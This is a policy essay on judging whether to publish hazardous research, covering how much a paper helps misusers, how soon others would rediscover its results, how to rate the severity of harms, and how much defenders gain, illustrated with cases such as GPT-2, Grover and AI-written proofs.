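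Organized groups can pool skills and equipment that a lone actor lacks, and insiders can get around checks that would stop a stranger. A government program is already so capable that its relative gain may be small, but even a small improvement could matter a great deal because it has the staff and laboratories to use it. Chan and colleagues therefore want separate uplift figures for each kind of user.

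Evidence on skilled users will take longer to gather. According to the organizer's post, expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the task is new research instead of an established procedure. These studies also need closer oversight, because a skilled team might produce something dangerous. Until researchers run them, a reviewer's estimate for a capable group should have a much wider range than the estimate for an amateur.

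## Estimating how soon others would find the result

A paper helps misusers only until they could have learned the same thing elsewhere. In the invented example of 20 groups, the paper adds 100 expected casualties for every year of lead time, so a two-year lead gives the earlier total of 200. If another laboratory would have published the same result a month later, the total would be about 8.

### Routes to the same knowledge

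Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish three ways misusers might get a result without the paper: they find it themselves, they get it from other misusers, or another researcher publishes it. A group that finds the result itself gains nothing from the paper, but other groups still do. How far the knowledge then spreads depends on who has it. Criminals often sell tools to one another, whereas an intelligence agency would probably keep a discovery to itself. If another researcher publishes the result, all misusers get access to it at once, including those who could never have found it themselves.

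Defenders can also discover a result independently. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a company like Facebook employs many AI researchers, so it may be more likely than anyone else to find a result about misuse of its own platform. In that case, publishing the result helps the company little, because it would soon have found it anyway.

A withheld result can also leak. Wasil and colleagues imagine employees who each have a 99.5 percent chance of keeping a secret. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is 92 percent if 500 employees know it and 39 percent if 100 do. Wasil and colleagues give 60 percent for the second case, but that is roughly the chance that nobody leaks it.

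### A simple model

Suppose five groups are working on the same problem, and each has a yearly discovery rate of 0.2, meaning that it would take five years on average. If the groups work independently and their rates stay constant, the rates add up to one discovery a year:

Expected lead time = 1 ÷ (5 × 0.2) = 1 year

The actual wait could be much shorter or longer, with a 22 percent chance that at least one group succeeds within three months and a 14 percent chance that none has succeeded after two years.

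The calculation also assumes that whoever finds the result will publish it. If only two of the five groups would publish, the combined rate is 0.4 per year and the expected lead time rises to two and a half years. Treating the groups as independent is another strong assumption. If all five are waiting for the same dataset, counting them as five separate chances underestimates the wait.

Reviewers can add up the rates for the different routes to a method. Suppose a criminal gang has a yearly rate of 0.05 for discovering the method on its own, 0.15 for getting it from other criminals and 0.3 for reading it in someone else's paper. The total is 0.5, so the expected lead time is two years.

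### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Shevlane and Dafoe would leave out the last of those rates. That would reduce the gang's total to 0.2 and raise the lead time from two years to five. If the same were true of all 20 groups in the invented example, the expected harm would rise from 200 casualties to 500.

Researchers have reason to ask what the whole field should do, as with papers that add little to the existing literature, because a prediction that others will publish can be self-fulfilling. Suppose two laboratories have the same dangerous result, and each expects the other to publish within a month. Each counts only one month of harm, or about 8 expected casualties, and publishes. If both had held back, misusers might have needed another five years to find the result. Together the laboratories have caused 500 expected casualties, even though each correctly predicted what the other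 would do.

Reviewers should consider how soon others would find a result because a laboratory doesn't control what other researchers publish. If a rival's preprint with the same result will appear next week anyway, withholding the paper protects people for only a week and gives up whatever good the paper would have done. A reviewer who ignored the preprint would be judging the harm of release as if the result could otherwise be kept secret.

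Which side is right depends on whether the other researchers would change their minds about publishing. If they are few and follow similar norms, one researcher's restraint can become a rule for all of them, and Shevlane and Dafoe's question is the better one. If they have already submitted their paper, or don't care what others think, the reviewer should count them. The reviewer can often find out by asking them. When that is impossible, it seems best to calculate the lead time both ways and show the decision-makers both figures.

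Both arguments apply to the weaknesses in internet cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that those two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The government asked them to pause, though it is unclear whether all did. Because so few companies were involved, a shared rule was feasible, and none had much excuse for publishing on the grounds that another would.

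But a rule for American companies does not stop anyone else. The joint statement posted by Anthropic cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Shevlane and Dafoe would also count discovery by misusers. VandeHei also reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, which would end the lead time even if no one else discovered the result.

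### How often people find the same thing

Sociologists have collected cases of independent discovery for a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them, including calculus and natural selection. Robert Merton reported on 264 cases in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). Of these, 179 involved two people or teams and 51 involved three. About a fifth of the repeats came within a year, but about a third took a decade or more.

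These collections show that independent discovery is common, but a reviewer can't use them to estimate how likely it is for a given paper, because the researchers looked for repeated discoveries and did not count the ones that nobody repeated. Merton also thought such counts were too low. Scientists often drop a project when somebody else publishes the answer, so many repeats never get finished.

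Software flaws provide better numbers, because researchers can count how many flaws in a known set are found again. Two studies from 2017 reached very different estimates. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 flaws unknown to the software's makers in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of them within a year, and less than 1 percent within 90 days. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used more than 4,300 flaws in *Taking Stock*, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent were independently rediscovered within a year. For the Android operating system, their estimate was 20 percent within 90 days.

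The studies' results differ mainly because they looked at different flaws. RAND's came from a private collection whose owners wanted flaws that would stay secret. RAND could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so it would have missed one that a foreign agency made and kept quiet. Herr, Schneier and Morris used public records of flaws reported in browsers and other popular software. Many people search such software at the same time, often with similar tools and in the hope of a reward.

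A reviewer could use the higher rate for an obvious next step in a crowded field and the lower one for an unusual idea that needed rare skills. Either rate might be too high for a scientific result, because finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, as Shevlane and Dafoe note.

### How long GPT-2 stayed out of reach

GPT-2 is the best-documented case in AI of others reproducing a withheld result. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built a somewhat weaker model of the same size and planned to release it. He decided against this after discussions with OpenAI and others. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

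In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied at Brown University, put their own version of GPT-2 online. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and adapted code from Grover, a fake-news generator that a University of Washington team had published. OpenAI released its full model in November.

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan and his collaborator wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily replicate the model, and that partial publication was therefore futile. Gokaslan also objected that OpenAI's delay was much longer than the month or so common for disclosing software flaws. But the replication took six months, even for skilled people with OpenAI's paper, its smaller models and another team's code. A delay of that length is useful if defenders have a way to use the time.

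The lead time for GPT-2 was for the trained weights only. OpenAI had published the idea and the method, so the case provides no evidence about how long others would have taken to come up with the idea themselves.

A reviewer who counts on the cost of computing to keep others from reaching a result should expect that barrier to weaken every year. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of about the same size in 24 hours for $672, less than a seventieth of what the Brown version had cost five years earlier.

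### Whether AI shortens lead times

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which calculations require an impractical number of additions and multiplications. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later that day, about four hours after Anthropic's, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

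The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought that Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs used similar techniques, but he explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic proved a stronger bound on the number of steps. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have copied the proof, because a copier would hardly have settled for a weaker result.

The releases came four hours apart, but the discoveries could have been weeks apart, because a company with a finished proof has every reason to publish it as soon as a rival does. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that the two companies had already both announced on October 26 that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers need for certain logic problems. Two same-day pairs within a month are probably not a coincidence,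 and the companies may well be timing their announcements in response to each other.

Even so, if Anthropic had kept its VP ≠ VNP proof secret, OpenAI would have had one to publish. That is a very short lead time for a problem that had been unsolved for more than 40 years. In the simple model, AI can both raise each group's rate and bring in new groups. If it doubled the rates of the original five groups and brought in five more working at the doubled rate, the expected lead time would fall from a year to three months.

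Famous mathematical problems are an extreme case, because several AI companies test their models on them. No company may be looking for a dangerous result in an obscure field. The most capable models are also unreleased, so only a few companies can use them. But Aaronson describes another result from the same day, a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Its human authors credited the main ideas to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. When the main idea comes from a model that many people can use, some other researchers can probably get it too.

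AI should shorten lead times much less for results that depend on new laboratory measurements, confidential data or very large training runs. It could also speed up misusers less than researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If the safeguards work, misusers will find such attacks more slowly than a trusted researcher with full access would.

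The older figures, including RAND's 5.7 percent, are therefore probably too low for work done entirely with mathematics or code. Better figures will be hard to get while companies withhold exact discovery dates, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing for the cryptographic weaknesses.

### The unilateralist's curse

Leahy held back a copy of GPT-2 in June 2019, but two months later Gokaslan and Cohen released one that anyone could download. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When several groups can each act alone on their own judgment, the most optimistic group decides for everybody. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

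Suppose that five groups have the same harmful paper, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.41

If five groups independently find a hazardous result and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one publishes is 41 percent. With 20 groups, it is 88 percent. To reduce the risk for five groups to 10 percent, each would have to lower its error rate to about 2 percent.

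Talking to one another helps the groups much more. If all five compared their judgments and followed the majority, their decision would be wrong only if at least three of them were wrong, and the chance of that is under 1 percent. The benefit is smaller if they all rely on the same mistaken evidence, because their errors are then not independent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that a group in this position be less willing to act alone than its own judgment would suggest. They also recognize that if any one group can block publication, the most pessimistic group decides, and useful papers stay secret.

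The advice is hard to follow in research because a group that sees no similar paper cannot tell whether others found the result and withheld it, which should worry the group, or never found it. The unilateralist's curse also partly supports the argument that someone else will publish anyway. When many groups have a result, one of them will probably publish it by mistake, and the careful groups will have delayed it only briefly.

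### Releasing a paper after others publish

Wasil and colleagues propose a way for researchers to delay publication without losing all the credit. The researchers write the paper, give it a verifiable time stamp and store it in an encrypted private repository, with a short statement of why they are not publishing. If another team publishes the same or a sufficiently similar finding, the researchers release the paper and the statement. If no other team does so within a set time, the researchers may publish anyway.

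Robert Hooke did something similar in the 1670s, when he published his law of springs as an anagram and gave the solution about two years later. The anagram let him prove the discovery was his without revealing it right away.

Researchers would have less reason to publish quickly for fear of losing priority. Wasil and colleagues admit that researchers would still have to share citations and press coverage with the team that published first. Somebody would also have to judge what counts as "sufficiently similar", and safety research might come out more slowly. To reduce that delay, Wasil and colleagues suggest letting authors appeal for an exemption.

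Withholding a paper until another team publishes the same finding limits the extra harm from releasing it, because the finding is already public. The paper may still contain other material that nobody else has published. If the other team published only a method, reviewers should judge the withheld paper's code and weights separately.

Publishing after a set time is harder to defend. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that others would find the result at a rate of 1 a year or 0.1 a year. The expected wait until someone else finds it is then five and a half years. After two years in which nobody publishes it, the slower rate has become much more likely, and the expected remaining wait is almost nine years. On these assumptions, the fact that nobody has published is a reason to keep waiting, unless a countermeasure has arrived. It makes more sense to review the paper again on the set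 date than to publish it automatically.

If many laboratories adopted the scheme, their time stamps would also show how far apart in time independent discoveries are, which release dates cannot.

### Signs a reviewer can check

Before estimating how soon others would find the result, a reviewer has to decide which result to consider. In November 2026, Anthropic shared findings on lattice cryptography, a leading basis for the newer encryption standards, with outside cryptographers. A group that includes several of them concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already far beyond practical reach. But the group thought it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future. For a paper reporting findings like these, the lead time that matters most is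 how much sooner its contents will enable someone to reach a practical attack, if one exists.

Most of the useful signs concern how many people could produce the result and how close they already are:

| What to check | Suggests a short lead time | Suggests a long lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent work | Recent preprints or talks stop one step short | Nobody else seems to be working on the problem |
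| The idea | An obvious next step from a well-known paper | An answer to a question that nobody had asked |
| The ingredients | The last one became available a month ago | All have been public for years, and nobody has combined them |
| Computing power | A university group can afford it | Only a few companies can |
| Data | Public | Confidential, or requires new measurements |
| Current AI models | They produce the result when given only the problem | They fail after many attempts |

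A reviewer should probably start by searching recent preprints, which takes an afternoon. The reviewer can also listen for rumors. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* on November 27 that AI companies would soon release a major advance in the theory of codebreaking, so a competitor who read it would have known roughly where to look.

The computing reported in a paper may cover only the final run. Someone who did not know the answer would also need computing power for the failed attempts. The test with an AI model has a similar weakness, because the reviewer already knows which problem to pose, and choosing the problem may have been the hardest part of the discovery. The reviewer should also run the test on a system where outsiders will not see the question.

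Reviewers will rarely be able to justify a single estimate from these signs. One reviewer might see two serious competitors, each with a discovery rate of 0.1 per year, which gives a lead time of five years. Another might see ten, each with a rate of 0.3, which gives four months. In the invented example, the expected harm would be 500 casualties under the first estimate and 33 under the second. If both estimates seem equally plausible, the reviewers should average the two lead times, which gives about 2.7 years, or 267 casualties. Averaging the discovery rates instead would give a lead time of only seven or eight months and greatly understate the expected harm.

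## Rating severity, breadth and reversibility

In the invented example of 20 groups, the paper leads to 0.04 extra attacks on average, so the expected harm is 0.04 × H, where H is the harm from one attack. The expected number of casualties is 2 if an attack hurts 50 people, 200 if it hurts 5,000, and 200,000 if it hurts 5 million. These totals don't distinguish victims who die from those who spend a week in bed.

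Reviewers look at three aspects of a harm. Severity is how bad it is for those it affects, breadth is how many it affects, and reversibility is whether anyone can undo it.

### Why the three need separate ratings

Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues showed in *CT-GAN* (2019) that a deep learning system could add signs of lung cancer to a patient's CT scan or remove them. Misuse could kill a patient, so the harm is severe, but it is also narrow because an attacker would first have to get into a hospital's network and would probably have a particular victim in mind.

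Software that writes fake product reviews, one of OpenAI's worries about GPT-2, does mild harm to many people. If it misled 10 million shoppers into wasting $20 each, few would remember the loss a month later, but together they would lose $200 million.

A model that matched anonymous posts to their authors might expose only a few hundred people and cause most of them nothing worse than embarrassment, but nobody could restore their anonymity.

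Reversibility is a matter of degree. People can replace a stolen password in a minute, a bank can refund a stolen payment in days, and a hospital can restore its files in weeks, but no one can replace a voice that has been copied. A reviewer can ask how long it would take to put the victims back where they were, and how much it would cost.

### Thresholds in numbers

AI companies have set thresholds of harm for their models, and a reviewer of papers could borrow them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks a model's abilities in an area most closely if the risk passes five tests:

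- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads to severe harm.
- Measurable: it can test models for the abilities that matter.
- Severe: the harm could meet the definition.
- Net new: nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can remedy it.

The last test excludes harms that are both slow and repairable. It includes sudden harms even if they are repairable, which makes sense because defenders would have no time to respond. 2021 is too early a baseline for a new paper.

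OpenAI also says it deals with many risks below this level of severity. It set the threshold high to make sure the worst risks would get enough attention, so a paper that falls below it is not necessarily safe to publish.

The April 2025 version still appears to be in force. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching its highest thresholds. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes a November OpenAI assessment that uses the same levels.

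OpenAI has a second, much lower bar for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU rules, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 300 people and injured nobody else would exceed this bar but fall far short of the first. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

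The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes kinds of harm but sets no threshold for deaths. It singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It lists effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse among the signs of a systemic risk, and leaves companies to define their own risk tiers. Reversibility also affects reporting deadlines. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies have two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, but five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

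In a 2025 *PLOS Computational Biology* paper, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues proposed a list of "dual-use capabilities of concern" for biological AI models. They want developers to prioritize abilities that could lead to large-scale harm to the public, such as a pandemic. Because this approach puts breadth first, a model that could help poison one person would be a low priority.

The UK government uses a finer scale to compare floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes five levels of impact across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* bases the scores on the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and gives example figures for deaths and costs. The table compares the UK scale with OpenAI's two thresholds and the definition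 of a catastrophe that Wasil and colleagues suggested for AI companies.

| Level | Deaths | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| UK level 1, minor | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| UK level 2, limited | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions of pounds |
| UK level 3, moderate | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions of pounds |
| OpenAI's legal bar | More than 50 in one incident | $1 billion |
| UK level 4, significant | 201 to 1,000 | Billions of pounds |
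| Wasil and colleagues' catastrophe | 1,000 | $1 billion |
| UK level 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI's severe harm | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

The UK scale is roughly logarithmic, with each limit on deaths five times the one below. This suits rough estimates, because two reviewers whose guesses differ by a factor of two will often choose the same level. Reviewers can also look up how the register rates comparable events. For instance, Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 register rates a cyberattack on water infrastructure as moderate. However, sorting harms into levels also causes errors.

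The thresholds also imply very different dollar values per death. Wasil and colleagues treat 1,000 deaths like a loss of $1 billion, or $1 million per death. OpenAI's legal threshold implies about $20 million per death, and its definition of severe harm about $100 million. Nobody meant these figures as prices, but a reviewer who adopts a threshold also adopts the value it implies. For example, a paper on bank fraud could count as catastrophic under Wasil and colleagues' definition but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

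### How rare catastrophes dominate the total

Most dangerous papers could lead to several outcomes, and the least likely is often the worst. Suppose a reviewer considers three for a biology paper:

| Outcome | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Large attack | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Pandemic | 0.01% | 10 million | 1,000 |

The pandemic accounts for almost 99 percent of the 1,012 expected deaths because it would kill 10,000 times as many people as the large attack and is only a hundred times less likely. The rarer of two outcomes always accounts for more expected deaths when its death toll is higher by a larger factor than its probability is lower.

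Ten million deaths is a realistic figure for a pandemic. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The 0.01 percent chance is a guess, and the whole result depends on it. If the true chance is one in a million, the total falls from 1,012 expected deaths to 22. If it is one in 1,000, the total rises to 10,012. The reviewer could not determine which of these is right from any record of past attacks.

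### Tiny probabilities and how to limit them

Critics of this reasoning say that it can justify withholding any paper. A worried reviewer of a routine paper on sorting photographs could imagine a one in a billion chance that it somehow contributes to the death of all 8 billion people, which comes to 8 expected deaths. That is more than the paper could plausibly cause in ordinary ways, and its authors can't prove that the chance is lower.

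Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging. In a 2009 dialogue by Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. The mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet, however little Pascal trusts him.

The photograph paper might also have a one in a billion chance of helping to prevent the same disaster. Without a specific reason to think it more likely to help cause the disaster than prevent it, the two chances cancel out. They don't cancel out for a paper on making a virus spread more easily, because there is an obvious reason to think harm more likely. Reviewers therefore need another way to keep an unreliable estimate from deciding the case, and there are three main proposals.

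One approach is to ignore implausible scenarios. The UK Government plans for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes, and UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) discounts extreme variations of health emergencies. But a numerical cut-off can be too lax for a whole field. If every reviewer ignored chances below one in 5,000, the field could publish 1,000 papers that each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be nearly 10 percent.

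OpenAI's plausibility test avoids this because it requires a chain of causes, not a minimum probability. Reviewers can also investigate the chain, for example by asking a virologist whether a particular step would work, even if they never agree on whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

Another proposal is to give a range instead of a single number. If the chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people is between one in a million and one in 1,000, the expected deaths are between 10 and 10,000. Reviewers who would publish even at 10,000, or withhold even at 10, can stop there. Otherwise, they know they need a better estimate of the probability. The worst case still dominates, though. If the two ends of the range are equally likely, the average is about 5,000 expected deaths, nearly all of which come from the upper end.

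The remaining proposal is to cap the number of deaths reviewers count from any one outcome. With a cap of 100,000, the pandemic would contribute 10 expected deaths, the same as the large attack. The cap prevents one guess from outweighing everything else, but it gives no weight to the other 9.9 million deaths.

The UK scale has a similar effect, since an event that kills 2,000 people and one that kills 10 million both score 5 for deaths. This makes it a poor way to decide which of two papers needs more protection, though it may be good enough for emergency planners, who prepare for consequences that many disasters share.

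It seems better to limit how much a speculative scenario can affect the decision. A scenario with no clear chain of causes might justify sending a paper to outside experts or delaying it for a month, but not withholding it. If a scenario would kill 10 million people, reviewers should count all of those deaths once someone has described the chain and specialists find each step credible, even if the probability remains very uncertain.

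### Harms that casualty figures miss

Surveillance may injure nobody directly, and its harm doesn't occur in a single incident. A reviewer can assess such cases using the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which define the severity of an impact by its scale, its scope and whether it can be remedied. These criteria are close to severity, breadth and reversibility, but they don't depend on counting deaths.

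Police in some countries could use a paper on recognizing faces in blurry video to identify protesters, who could then go to prison, so the harm could be severe. It could also extend to everyone who walks past a camera. A government could later delete the images, but it could not give back the years in prison. A reviewer can describe the severity, breadth and reversibility of this harm in words, without making up an equivalent number of deaths.

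Fraud losses can be measured in money, but thresholds for single incidents can miss them. If criminals used cloned voices to take $2,000 from each of a million people, the victims would lose $2 billion. That is twice OpenAI's legal threshold, but each theft would fall far below it. The total also doesn't show how seriously the victims are affected, since $2,000 is an annoyance to some people and several months' food to others. Reviewers should therefore record the total loss, the number of victims and what a typical loss would mean to them.

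Loss of trust is even harder to rate, because it happens over years and any one paper contributes only a little. Convincing fake recordings, for example, gradually weaken genuine ones as evidence. The UK Government uses a separate method to assess gradual risks, which it calls "chronic", and lists the evolving impact of AI among them. A reviewer could also assess loss of trust separately, by describing what people would no longer be able to rely on and whether anything could replace it.

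How a company defines severe harm can determine which risks it assesses before release, as OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would stop assessing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, including in elections. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It kept its ban on political manipulation and continued to investigate misuse of its products.

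In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society has to respond to some kinds of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI. Harmful manipulation has since returned in OpenAI's legal framework, though without defined levels. The company still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

That is a reasonable position for a hosted model, because the company can watch for influence campaigns and close the accounts behind them. Researchers who publish a paper can't do this, so if they don't consider manipulation before publication, they will have little chance to address it afterward.

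### Publication is permanent, but a delay can end

Authors can retract a paper and delete its code, but they can't delete the copies that other people have made. If they delay publication instead, they can still publish later. This difference gives reviewers a reason to wait that the formula for expected extra harm omits.

Suppose a paper has an 80 percent chance of averting 300 casualties, because defenders will use it, and a 20 percent chance of causing 500. Publishing today averts 240 − 100 = 140 casualties on average, so it is better than never publishing. But suppose a test could show within six months whether the paper would avert or cause casualties, and the delay would reduce the number averted from 300 to 250. If the reviewers wait and publish only after a good result, they avert 0.8 × 250 = 200 casualties on average, 60 more than by publishing today.

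The advantage depends on two things:

- The reviewers have to learn something. If the test were uninformative and they published anyway, they would avert only 200 − 100 = 100 casualties, which is worse than publishing today.
- The delay has to be cheap enough. If it cut the benefit from 300 to 150, waiting would avert 120 casualties, and immediate publication would again be the better choice. The break-even point is a benefit of 175.

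The example also assumes that nobody else publishes the result during the six months. If another group did, the authors would have lost some of the benefit without preventing the harm.

The permanence of a release can justify delaying it for a specific purpose, such as a test, a consultation or time for a patch. It is also a reason to release the safest parts first, because authors can add code to a published paper later but cannot take it back. It does not justify an open-ended delay, which can become permanent because nobody is responsible for ending it.

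Delaying publication can also do lasting harm, even though the authors can later end the delay. If a paper describes a flaw in hospital software that criminals are already exploiting, each month of delay may lead to patients' deaths, which are as irreversible as any that publication could cause.

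## Countermeasures and the benefit to defenders

Publishing a flaw in hospital software does the most good when criminals already know about it. If no criminal knows about the flaw or would have found it without the paper, a patch only stops attacks that the paper made possible.

Countermeasures affect the formula for expected extra harm in two ways. If a countermeasure blocks attacks that the paper enables, it lowers Δp, the marginal uplift. If it stops attacks that would have happened without the paper, it adds to D, the harm that defenders avert because they have the paper. Suppose a patch halves the 200 expected casualties in the invented example of 20 groups, and also prevents 150 casualties from a gang that already had the technique. The expected extra harm is 100 − 150 = −50, so publication makes people safer. A reviewer who also counted the 100 casualties prevented among the 20 groups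 in D would get −150, which overstates the benefit by 100 casualties.

### Five questions about defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe list what determines whether a publication helps defenders. Put as questions, in their order, the factors are:

1. Would defenders have known anyway? A paper can give them an idea for a defense or simply warn them. The warning is valuable if a system has many hidden weaknesses and the paper reveals one, but redundant if there is a single obvious misuse.
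2. Can they absorb and apply the result? They need the skill and resources, and the knowledge has to be useful for defense. The design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.
3. How many more people will work on a fix?
4. Does an effective fix exist? The weakness may be superficial or fundamental. Detecting the attack may or may not be enough to stop or deter it, and some attacks overwhelm any defense.
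5. What does it cost to spread the fix? A company can change its own website in one place, but a new kind of lock has to go into every door.

A bad answer to one question can cancel good answers to the others. Having more researchers work on a fix achieves nothing if no fix is possible, and even if they find one that works, it achieves little if nobody can afford to install it.

The answers for a typical software flaw, a weakness in master-key locks and an AI method for imitating people would be roughly these:

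| Question | Software flaw | Master-key weakness | AI imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would defenders have known? | Often not | Most building owners would not | Large technology companies probably would |
| Can they use the result? | Yes, the vendor's programmers can | Only with a locksmith's help | Companies can, but most people who answer a telephone can't |
| Who will work on a fix? | The vendor, often at once | Lock makers | Researchers who build detectors |
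| Is there an effective fix? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Giving up master keys | Only partial ones |
| What does it cost to spread? | Little, because many programs update themselves | A great deal, because someone has to change each lock | A great deal, because people have to change their habits |

In 2003, the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to one door could work out the master key that opens every door in the building. Blaze wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up the master-key system. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Blaze came from computer security, where researchers routinely publish flaws. The two professions had different habits partly because locks, unlike software, can't be fixed with a downloaded update.

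AI imitation is even harder to fix. The criminals who copied a chief executive's voice exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which people don't want to give up. Software that detects copied voices might have to monitor phone calls and use a lot of computing power, and it might sometimes flag genuine callers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

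OpenAI called the staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In software security, responsible disclosure gives a vendor time to fix a flaw before the details are published. The delay in releasing GPT-2 couldn't help in the same way, because the weakness was the public's tendency to believe what it reads, which no vendor could fix.

Some AI papers resemble reports of software flaws. If researchers find a way around the safeguards of one company's chatbot, the company can often change the system for all its users at once. Reviewers should therefore ask what the attack exploits to judge whether it can be fixed this way.

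### Whether defenders need the attack itself

Some researchers think defenders are better off with a working copy of the attack. In 2019, one team built Grover, a fake-news generator, to study how a malicious person might use AI. The team published the code. For several months it sent the larger models' weights to researchers who asked by email, and then it released them to everyone. It argued that malicious actors could easily build such a model themselves, that defenders need to know the attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy is a poor form of security.

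*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers et al., 2019) reported that a detector built from the text generator Grover distinguished Grover's articles from human-written ones with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the best other detectors. On that test, defenders with access to the generator did much better than those without it.

But a detector with 92 percent accuracy flags mostly genuine articles when fakes are rare. Suppose a website receives 100,000 articles, of which 100 are fake, and the detector misclassifies 8 percent of each kind. It catches 92 fakes but also flags nearly 8,000 genuine articles. Attackers can also use a detector to discard the fakes it catches. When the team did this with its own detector, the remaining fakes were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. This is a reason to give a detector to platforms without making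 it freely available.

Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, also argued for openness, but the reasons changed. Socher first criticized OpenAI's delay on the grounds that language models were not dangerous. When Salesforce released its own model, Socher said that such models do carry dangers, and that researchers need access to them to expose and guard against malicious uses. Both positions favored publication. If a reviewer would publish whether or not a model is dangerous, the argument about defenders isn't affecting the decision.

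The argument that publication helps defenders is strongest when outsiders are likely to find solutions that insiders would miss. The legal scholar Peter Swire made this point in 2004 by comparing open-source software with military defenses. Publishing a program's code helps its defenders because many programmers can find and repair the flaws. An army doesn't publish a map of its land mines, because outsiders have little to teach it about them. By the same reasoning, defenders gain more from a paper on detecting generated text, which many research groups could improve on, than from the release of a model's weights that only spammers want.

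### A toxin that seemed to have no antitoxin

Botulinum toxins, which cause the paralyzing disease botulism, are among the most poisonous substances known. By 2013 scientists had recognized seven types, A to G, and doctors treated botulism with antitoxins matched to them. That October, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of California's public health department reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a sick infant made what looked like an eighth type, which they called H. In tests on mice, none of the standard antitoxins neutralized it.

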